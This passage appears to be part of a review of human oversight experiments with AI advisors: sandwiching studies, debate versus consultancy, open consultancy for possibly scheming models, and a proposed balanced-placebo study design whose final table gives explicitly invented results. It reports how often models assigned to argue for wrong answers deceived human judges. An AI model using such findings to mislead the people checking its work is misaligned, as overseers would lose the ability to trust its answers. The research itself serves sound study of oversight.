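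| Task | Messages before right answers | Messages before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On MMLU, people who sent more messages or restarted the conversation were less likely to answer correctly. On QuALITY, conversation length made no detectable difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people working on MMLU may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. As with the bird pictures, people using this strategy could outperform both the model alone and unaided people without detecting any of the model's errors.

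The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People presumably ask more about questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong, so longer conversations would go with lower accuracy even if every extra message helped. The statistical tests also treat about 400 answers as independent, although in the original experiment they came from four people. One participant who talked more and knew less could have produced much of the pattern.

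People in the original experiment sent nearly five messages per MMLU question and restarted the conversation twice on average, so they weren't just asking for the answer and copying it. But the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that people can check a lot and still miss the faults.

### Questions that people couldn't answer alone

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants probably couldn't answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. They couldn't look anything up. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the questioning techniques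 that Bowman's participants had found useful.

The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards (95% interval 68% to 74%), but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers.

The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the 768 final answers.

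| | Model originally right | Model originally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant right | about 475 | 72 |
| Participant wrong | about 100 | 120 |

Participants therefore avoided 72 of the model's mistakes but got about 100 questions wrong that it had originally answered correctly.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants avoided a mistake. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer, so believing it would have been enough. Another 12 either had some other explanation, such as the participant already knowing the answer or entering the opposite of what they meant, or showed no sign that the participant had learned anything useful. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several of its replies, or both.

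Those 40 cases look like error detection, and they make up about a fifth of the 192 questions the model originally got wrong. But the researchers didn't analyse the roughly 100 cases in which the model was originally right and people ended up wrong. A model that contradicts itself when it is wrong may also do so when it is right, especially under persistent questioning. If contradictions also led people to abandon many right answers, looking for them was not a reliable way to find errors.

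Half of the participants also read a model-written argument for each option before they asked questions. They scored 73% and the other half scored 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments did make people more cautious. Someone who began 50% sure of the model's original answer would on average have ended up about 74% sure after reading both arguments, and 83% sure without them.

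People who had read both arguments did significantly better when the model was originally wrong, and no worse when it was right. If the whole four-point gain came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions rose by about 16 points. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because people who had merely become more sceptical should also have rejected more right answers. However, it came from an exploratory analysis. The planned test of whether the arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones found no significant effect. People's probability estimates were also less accurate with the arguments than without them.

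The researchers also tried to reuse people's questioning strategies. They showed GPT-3.5 one participant's conversation at a time and told it to imitate the person's approach on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. The best conversations, from someone who had talked to the model at length, raised its score to 84.9%. The best result out of 192 may be partly luck, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that the long exchanges worked by making the model reconsider its answers, rather than because the person was especially good at evaluating its claims.

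### Twenty minutes of web research

In the second study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without help from AI.

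| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with suggested research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Research without AI | 73% | 12 points |

The suggested questions did not help. In the first wave of the study, participants who got them did slightly worse than those who didn't, perhaps because many of the questions were poor. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. In the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each right answer and allowed more time, the disadvantage disappeared.

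The people without AI did about as well on average, but ten people are too few for a precise comparison. Their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%, and the researchers did not assign people to this group at random. The spread of scores is more informative than the average. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Those who had seen GPT-4's answers mostly scored close to its 75%. Deference would produce this clustering, because people who follow the same advisor make the same mistakes. The AI may have helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones.

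Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research. Their confidence rose more when the answers were right, but on average it also rose when they were wrong, including in the second wave, when participants had money at stake. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if the claim didn't settle the question.

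It can be reasonable to become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer rests on five claims, four of which are true, and a participant has time to look up two of them. In 60% of cases both are true, which gives the participant good reason to trust the answer more. In the other 40%, the participant finds the false claim and should trust the answer far less. A good checker's confidence should therefore fall on average over many wrong answers. In this study, participants' confidence rose, so they must have either overlooked false claims or given too much weight to true ones.

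Participants might have accepted GPT-4's wrong answers even without confirmation bias. GPT-4 learned largely from web text, and it may have been wrong on these 12 questions because the most accessible web pages are misleading or hard for a non-expert to interpret. People who had never seen its answers might then have tended to choose the same wrong options. Separate results on these questions for the ten people without AI would give a first indication of whether this happened.

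Confirmation bias is also easy to confuse with deference. *What's the Difference?* (2026), on people who used AI to diagnose themselves, points out that deference alone would make people change many answers when the AI contradicts them and none when it agrees. The number of changed answers therefore can't show confirmation bias. The study also measured confidence and concludes that both biases were present.

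### Three explanations of the original gain

Bowman's participants may have outperformed the model by knowing some answers and deferring on the others, by getting better answers out of the model, or by catching its errors. Some evidence supports each explanation.

Participants could have reached their MMLU score just by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Someone who knew 43 of 100 answers and guessed the rest would score 57 alone, and about 76 by accepting the model's direct answers on the unfamiliar questions. Participants scored 75.4. Recchia's first study also fits this explanation, because the advantage over the model disappeared when people had little knowledge of their own. But its participants may simply have had too little practice, since they answered only four questions each, with no feedback in between. They also worked with a model that was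 harder to beat than the one in Bowman's study.

Better questions could also have raised the score, because the model's accuracy depended on how people asked. Bowman's team raised its MMLU accuracy from 57.2% to 65.6% by giving it example questions and selecting the best of 20 attempts at reasoning. Participants found similar techniques, such as asking for the steps of a calculation or presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question. They could therefore have improved the score by asking good questions and believing the answers, without catching any errors.

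The strongest evidence of error detection comes from QuALITY. Participants had the story, so they could ask the model for a quotation and search the text for it. When the model only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term they could search for. Recchia and colleagues accept that knowing and deferring doesn't explain the gain on this task. But participants may also have used the model to find relevant passages, then read those and worked out the answer themselves, without needing to judge the model's answer.

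More recent experiments suggest that people with AI assistance gain mostly where the model is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People working alone were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the wider set of questions, so people had few chances to correct the model from their own knowledge. Bowman's participants probably had many more, so relying on the model except where you know the answer yourself should add less as models improve.

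Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that people were less accurate with AI assistance on questions that the model got wrong by itself. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as recognising deception or unsafe plans. One group saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On the questions that the model got wrong, the majority answer of three people was right 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% with it. On questions that the model got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with assistance. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without assistance and 61.7% with it, so the loss isn't visible in the total. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the changes.

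Deference can't fully explain this loss, because the candidates appeared in random order and participants didn't know which one the model ranked highest. Yet when the top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, participants who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on one deception task and 16% on a task about values. Either the model wrote more convincing rationales for the candidates it ranked highest, or whatever led it to rank a wrong answer highest also made that answer plausible to people.

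### Why a control advisor is needed

None of these experiments can show how often people catch errors, because right and wrong advice came with different questions, as in the mammogram experiment, and those questions may not have been equally hard. In the experiments with free conversation, the advice also varied. GPT-3.5 sometimes changed its answer, and Bowman's participants could finish a conversation without the model ever choosing an option.

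A control advisor would solve both problems, because the researchers would decide which answer the assistant supports. Suppose half of Bowman's participants had talked to an assistant that always argued for the right answer, and the other half to one that argued for a wrong answer to the same questions. With the misleading assistant, people who answer what they know and defer on the rest would get only the 43 questions they know. Skill at asking questions alone would not raise their score, since no wording would get the right answer from an assistant designed to hide it. Anyone who scored well above 43 would have had to recognize that some of its arguments were wrong.

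The same method would test for confirmation bias in Recchia's second study. On each question, half of the participants would read an AI-written case for one option and half a case for the other, before everyone did the same 20 minutes of research. If people became more confident in whichever option they had read about, the AI's answer would be influencing how they did their research or interpreted what they found. If both groups moved towards the same wrong option, the cause would be the web pages or the participants' ability to understand them.

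## Advisors assigned to argue for the wrong answer

The sandwiching experiments lacked a control in which the assistant argues for a wrong answer on instruction. Research on AI debate has included this control since 2023, in the form of consultancy. The consultant's assigned answer is no more informative than a random advisor's, but the arguments for it may be very informative. A consultant assigned the right answer can point to real evidence, while one assigned the wrong answer has to hide that evidence or explain it away.

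Because the consultant is right half the time, the overseer's score has a simple meaning:

accuracy = ½ + ½ (acceptance when right − acceptance when wrong)

Anyone who scores well above 50% must therefore have known something already or learned something from the arguments.

### Stories the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on questions about invented stories, where general knowledge was little help. The questions were hard ones from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used, and each right answer was paired with a tempting wrong one. The consultant could read the science-fiction story that the question was about. The judge saw only the consultant's arguments and short quotations that the consultant chose, which the software marked as genuine. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each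 answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Judges could question the consultant for as many rounds as they liked. In other sessions, they judged a debate in which each debater could attack the other's claims. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge could see the same amount of text either way. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and experts. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human experts, but the judges were always people.

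| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference.

Even the 74% is good evidence that the judges detected errors, since always accepting the consultant's answer would have scored 50% and the judges knew almost nothing beforehand. But the average doesn't show how the judges treated each kind of consultant. The figure below for honest human consultants is calculated from the others, assuming half of the consultants were honest.

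| Consultant | Judge right, honest consultant | Judge right, dishonest consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |

Dishonest people deceived the judges 40% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges leaned towards accepting what people told them (a response bias, c, of about −0.5) and towards rejecting what GPT-4 told them (a c of about +0.2). Their sensitivity (d') was about 1.4 with people and 1.8 with GPT-4.

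Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was bad at lying. A judge who caught it in a clumsy falsehood, or got it to argue for the other answer, had strong evidence that it was defending the wrong one. When GPT-4 was honest, judges got no equally clear sign, so their doubts remained. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story per round as human experts did, and about a quarter of what it quoted as a consultant was repetition. Judges learned the right answer after every session, so they could learn its habits. With roughly 38 sessions of each kind, the difference between 87% and 74% could be chance, but the difference between GPT-4's lies and people's lies is too large to be chance.

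The judges' mistakes show why it is hard to question a single advisor. In 52% of the wrong verdicts on human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge has to suspect that a damaging passage exists before asking for it, while a debater who has read the story can quote it. In the debates that judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had overlooked or misused important evidence (46%).

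Judges were also overconfident. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Someone who said "50%" at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of that. They picked the right answer three times in four, but their confident mistakes lowered their average so much that they would have scored about as well by always answering 50%. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

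The comparison is imperfect because the researchers started collecting data in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over those months.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as the experts, and this time debate helped. Quanta Magazine quotes Michael's explanation that the models had become "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". The table compares both protocols with judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

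| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The gap between debate and consultancy was ten points for human judges, the same as in 2023, and 22 points for the language model judge. Much of the model's larger gap probably reflects its tendency to agree with the consultant. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that Khan's model judge sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 90 answers in 100, when only 50 are right, accepts at least 40 wrong ones, so it can't score above 60%. In a debate, the judge can't agree with both sides, so this tendency doesn't lower its accuracy.

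Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive by having one model write up to 32 versions of each argument and another pick the most convincing. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so the selection mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones.

Arnesen and colleagues wanted a stronger baseline. Their judge, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before any consultant had been trained to persuade it. They trained the judge further on verdicts from human judges so that it would treat the consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong. They then broke the difference between consultancy and debate into steps, using 433 questions about stories the judge could not read.

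| What the judge considers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing a case for each answer, although neither consultant saw the other's arguments. That leaves two points for debate itself, but rebuttal may not explain them, because the judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply. The debaters had also been trained differently. During training, the debating model nearly doubled the amount of text it quoted from the story. The consultant also became more convincing, but 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first, and the judge became no more accurate.

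If this carries over to people, an overseer could get most of the benefit of debate by asking one model to argue for both answers. The evidence from people is weaker. In Recchia's first study, reading an argument for each option raised accuracy by four percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether judges answer more accurately with debate than without help. They used nine sets of questions, with language models as judges. Debate helped most judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. It helped little or not at all on mathematics, science and logic, where the judge had the same material as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy on every type of task, so a researcher who compared only those two would have concluded that debate helped on all of them.

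### A score that does not depend on who is right

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to using accuracy at all, because it depends on how often the consultant happens to defend the truth. They tested their alternative, the agent score difference, on 100 school mathematics problems with the small model GPT-4o-mini as judge. For these results they replaced logarithms with squared errors, to avoid infinite scores. Their formula then simplifies to

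score = 2 × (belief in a truthful advisor − belief in a lying advisor)

where belief is the probability that the judge gives to the advisor's answer. The last column of the table is half the score, in percentage points. For the judge alone, it is the gap between belief in the right answer and belief in the wrong one.

| Set-up | Score | Gap in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
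| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

A judge that could solve most of these problems alone did far worse after talking to a consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute the decline to the conversation, because a single argument didn't cause a similar drop. But the instructions also differed, since only the consultant was told to answer questions "with the sole goal of convincing" the judge.

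In the simplified formula, the gap in belief is the same as the difference in acceptance rates in the accuracy formula at the start of this section, with probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts. So when a coin toss assigns the consultant's answer, this score always ranks the protocols in the same order as the average probability that the judge gives to the right answer, although the logarithmic version of the score can rank them differently. The objection to accuracy is therefore strong for open consultancy but much weaker for assigned consultancy.

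The complaint that consultancy is easy to beat is still valid, because a judge may do worse with a consultant than with no help. This limits what we can conclude when debate beats consultancy. But a researcher who wants to know whether people can tell a truthful advisor from a lying one needs consultancy regardless of how it compares with debate.

### Letting the consultant choose

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) questioned whether researchers should assign the answer at all. Roger argues that a developer can let a model that may be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, choose which answer to defend, provided that training rewards it for the most convincing answers and justifications it can produce. If the truth is easier to defend, the model earns the most reward by choosing it.

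Khan replied that judges in consultancy have great trouble telling truth from lies. Khan could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one would probably accept it. In a debate, the judge can compare the two and see which is better. The disagreement is about whether a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when the judge hears only one side, which is an empirical question.

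Kenton and colleagues' results favour Khan. When their consultant could choose which answer to argue for (open consultancy), it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with pictures. The judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When the model had to defend its choice against an opponent, the judges noticed far more of its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones. On the questions with a hidden text, open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy than debate, because a judge does well by trusting a consultant that is right 88% of the time.

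Kenton and colleagues took these figures for open consultancy from existing assigned sessions, selecting those in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have given anyway. The judges therefore had no more reason to trust these consultants than any others, yet they did worse against the model's own wrong answers than against wrong answers in general. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, assigning answers leads researchers to overestimate how well judges catch natural errors, as does planting faults in easy cases.

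### What the judge expects

The shortcut also left out the expectations people have of an advisor outside the laboratory. Someone who asks a chatbot a question expects the answer to be right, while a judge in consultancy knows that half of the answers are wrong. Two equally skilled people will behave very differently under these expectations, even if both reason perfectly.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the advisor is right equal the prior odds (those before hearing the argument) multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the argument. If half of the advisor's answers are wrong, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so slight evidence of a mistake justifies rejection. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and the judge should reject an answer only when the argument looks at least nine times as likely to come from an advisor who is wrong as from one who is right. The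 table shows the best decisions for a judge with moderate skill (a d' of 1) who knows how accurate the advisor is.

| Advisor right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Gain over always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 31% | 69% | 19 points |
| 75% | 95% | 73% | 78% | 3 points |
| 90% | over 99% | 96% | 90% | 0.1 points |

The judge's skill is the same in every row. With the best advisor, the judge accepts 96% of the errors, and rejecting more answers would lower the overall score. So people who reject 60% of a dishonest consultant's answers in a laboratory would not necessarily reject 60% of a trusted model's mistakes.

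In practice, judges' skill probably changes too. The calculation assumes that judges read every argument with equal care, but careful reading gains almost nothing when the advisor is right 90% of the time, and most people would reasonably stop doing it. Judges who expect lies will look for them, ask for quotations and compare replies. Consultancy therefore measures what people can detect when they are on guard, which is likely more than they detect in ordinary use.

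Counting only right answers also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer could kill a patient and rejecting a right one wastes ten minutes, the overseer should be far more suspicious than the table indicates, even of an excellent advisor.

Suspicion can make judges reject right answers, as it did for the judges who rejected 26% of GPT-4's. A language model judge can become too suspicious as well. After Arnesen and colleagues corrected their judge's tendency to agree too often, it sided with the consultant in only 36% of cases until further training made the consultant more persuasive.

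### Claims that people already have opinions about

Judges have no prior knowledge of an invented story, but overseers usually know something about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In each session, a participant judged a factual claim, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, then judged it again after three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters. The models could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions with a consultant and 448 with debaters.

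Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while their accuracy with a consultant fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Readers can use the published breakdown to calculate how often the judges agreed with the consultant before and after the conversation.

| | Consultant right (218 sessions) | Consultant wrong (230 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed beforehand | 62% | 39% |
| Judge agreed afterwards | 84% | 63% |

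The consultant raised judges' agreement with it by a little over 20 points whether it was right or wrong. Judges ended up accepting more right answers than wrong ones, but their first answers had already shown nearly the same difference. Their own knowledge can explain all of it, so the difference need not mean that they detected the consultant's errors. Judges gave up the right answer in 71 of the 140 sessions in which they started with it and the consultant argued against it.

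The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to about 56% with a consultant, while the sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. People with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debates. All 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so these percentages are less certain than they would be if each session had involved a different person.

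Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, with 507 participants. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each participant chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, once before the arguments and again after them.

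Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and went from 51.25% to 48.75% among people who had a consultant.

The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group had also started well below 50%, so it had more mistakes to correct. Better evidence for debate comes from two further groups, who read a debate and then discussed it with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups that read a debate, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% before any discussion, and 59% is clearly above chance. The results for every group are weakened by the fact that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them.

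Language models did not benefit in the same way. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same material without instructions about what to believe, its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% with a consultant and from 85% to 79% with a debate, although the second fall was not statistically significant. Much of the evidence on debate comes from model judges, so it is a poor guide to what people would do.

### Does AI still argue badly for falsehoods?

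In 2023, GPT-4 deceived judges only 13% of the time, but newer results suggest that this reassuring finding no longer holds. In consultancy experiments, talking to a model should raise judges' accuracy if the model argues well for true answers and badly for false ones. Talking to GPT-4 raised accuracy in 2023, but accuracy did not rise with GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the false arguments were about as persuasive as the true ones. Carro and colleagues' result suggests the same, but their study had 80 people and could have missed a moderate difference.

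The weaker results on real-world claims may owe as much to a missing safeguard as to better lying by the models. A user who asks a chatbot about masks has no software to mark which statements are genuine, whereas judges in 2023 could demand genuine quotations from a story that contained the answer. Khan and colleagues kept this safeguard, and human judges still scored 78% with a consultant, even though the study used a newer version of GPT-4 and selected the most convincing of 16 drafts. In a separate test with a model as judge, accuracy fell when the experts could argue but not quote, because the dishonest ones could lie more easily.

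Reluctance to argue for wrong answers probably also explains some of the early weakness. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and reduced the problem by rewriting the instructions and choosing wrong answers that the story made plausible. Kenton and colleagues likewise warn that training for honesty may have handicapped their dishonest consultants. A reluctant model is a poor adversarial advisor because the judge may be detecting its unwillingness to lie rather than an error in its argument.

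*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent measurement of persuasive skill. In its first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who helped choose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than that.

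Most of that advantage came from the length of the AI systems' replies. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as debaters who had since practised against the AI that beat them. Consultancy experiments also limit length. Khan and colleagues allowed a consultant 300 words per argument, and Michael and colleagues allowed 1,500 characters. Such limits may remove part of the advantage a model has in an ordinary chat.

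Policies have no right answer, though, so Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment cannot show that AI systems defend falsehoods as well as truths. A persuader who relies on large amounts of information should find a false answer harder to defend, because fewer true facts support it, but can compensate by inventing facts if nobody checks them. Some evidence also suggests that a careful checker can resist such arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes two tests in which one model deliberately defended wrong answers and a second model rejected most of the defences, but no people took part.

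The 13% figure is therefore almost certainly too low for current models. In 2023, skilled human debaters deceived judges 40% of the time under the same rules, and today's models are at least as persuasive. Judges accepted 63% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, which is the more relevant figure for claims about the real world, where no software verifies the evidence. However, 39% of the judges had already agreed with those answers before the conversation.

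## What each control isolates and how to build a study with it

Consultancy experiments provide little evidence about what people would do with an advisor they trust, and the other designs also have limitations. The table compares nine of the experiments, and its last column covers four influences on overseers' answers: deference, their own knowledge, error detection and the expectation that AI will help.

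| Experiment | What researchers told overseers | What the advisor did | What they measured | What the design can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless numbers (Schultze and colleagues) | The advice is useless | Gave numerical estimates | Weight of advice | Own knowledge from the pull of the advice |
| Word puzzles (Kosch and colleagues) | AI adapts the puzzles | Nothing | Expected and actual scores | Expectation from real help |
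| Colonoscopy (Wang and colleagues) | Not which system was on | Gave real or sham alerts | Adenoma detection rate | Expectation from the effect of real alerts |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | The AI is a new product | Gave 12 wrong answers in 40 | Accuracy with right and wrong advice | None of the four |
| Respiratory failure (Jabbour and colleagues) | Not which model they saw | Gave standard or biased scores | Accuracy with and without advice | Own knowledge from the effect of advice |
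| Headlines (Danry and colleagues) | An AI rates the headlines | Mislabelled about half | Change in belief | The pull of a bare label from that of an argument |
| Coding (Dissanayake and colleagues) | The automatic checks are basic | Wrote code with planted faults | Faults fixed | Error detection from deference |
| Sandwiching (Bowman and colleagues) | The model is often wrong | Answered normally | Accuracy with and without the model | Own knowledge from everything the model adds |
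| Consultancy (Michael and colleagues) | The advisor is right half the time | Argued for an assigned answer | Accuracy with right and wrong advice | Error detection from deference and own knowledge |

No design separates all four. Separating them would require a group that gets no advice, identical advice described in two ways, and right and wrong answers to the same questions, each with real reasons and with empty ones. A single study can include all these comparisons if it varies what people believe about the advisor separately from what the advisor does.

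### The balanced placebo design

Alcohol researchers solved a similar problem in 1973, when most experts assumed that alcohol itself made alcoholics lose control of their drinking. *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995) describes how Marlatt, Demming and Reid tested this. They asked alcoholics and social drinkers to compare the taste of several drinks, and secretly measured how much each person drank. They varied both what people believed they were drinking and what was in the glass. This is now called the balanced placebo design.

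| | Received alcohol | Received no alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Told it was alcohol | Alcohol and belief | Belief only |
| Told it was not alcohol | Alcohol only | Neither |

How much people drank depended on their beliefs and not on the alcohol itself. In dozens of later experiments, belief also influenced aggression, anxiety and humour, but the alcohol caused most of the impairment of movement and memory. An expectation can therefore affect one outcome much more than another, so a study of AI advice should not use stated trust as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

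An ordinary placebo-controlled drug trial has no group that gets the drug without believing they are getting it. Researchers subtract the placebo group's improvement from the drug group's, which gives the drug's own effect only if the effects of drug and belief are additive. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* presents the balanced design as a way to test this assumption. The assumption could easily fail with AI advice, because trust in an advisor helps when the advice is good but may stop people from checking the advice when it is bad.

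*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) is the closest precedent with AI. In its first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some people read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. The stated accuracy affected how often people adopted the model's answer, but the effect was smaller after they learned halfway through that the model had been right 80% of the time. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy had little or no effect after people learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time.

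*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also varied the model's confidence. Whether people followed the model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence. These experiments separate belief from experience well. But Yin and colleagues' model gave only a yes-or-no prediction, so participants had no reasoning to check for mistakes.

### Seven arms and one question

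A study of oversight could use 40 two-option questions and three advisors, each of which gives an answer and a one-sentence reason. The normal advisor is a working AI system that gets 32 questions right. The degraded advisor is the same system, but the researchers reverse 12 of its right answers, leaving 20. The random advisor also gets 20 questions right, but which 20 is decided by chance, and its reasons are uninformative.

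Half of the participants with each advisor read that it scored about 90% in earlier tests, and the other half read that it scored about 60%. That makes six groups, or arms, and a seventh arm gets no advice. Each participant stays in one arm and learns the correct answers only at the end. The researchers reverse different answers for different participants, so the same question comes with right advice for some people and wrong advice for others.

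Suppose one question is whether the Suez Canal opened before or after 1860. It opened in 1869.

| Advisor | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | After 1860 | Digging began in 1859 and took ten years. |
| Degraded | Before 1860 | Digging began in 1859 and took ten years. |
| Random | Before 1860 (by chance) | Records of the canal's construction support this answer. |
| None | | |

With the normal advisor, people who answer "after 1860" may have known the date, calculated it or believed the advisor. If fewer people accept this answer under the 60% description than under the 90% description, the difference is due to what they believed about the advisor.

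With the degraded advisor, someone who knows nothing about the canal can still add ten years to 1859 and reject the answer. People who read the 60% description have more reason to do that sum. The random advisor's reason would fit either answer, so people can reject its answer because they know the date or distrust the system, but not because they found a mistake in the reason. In the arm without advice, people answer from knowledge or guess.

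The next table gives invented results across all questions. For the arm without advice, "accepted" means a person's answer happened to match the one an advisor would have given.

| Arm | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 points |
| Random, described as 90% accurate | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Random, described as 60% accurate | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
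| Degraded, described as 90% accurate | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Degraded, described as 60% accurate | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

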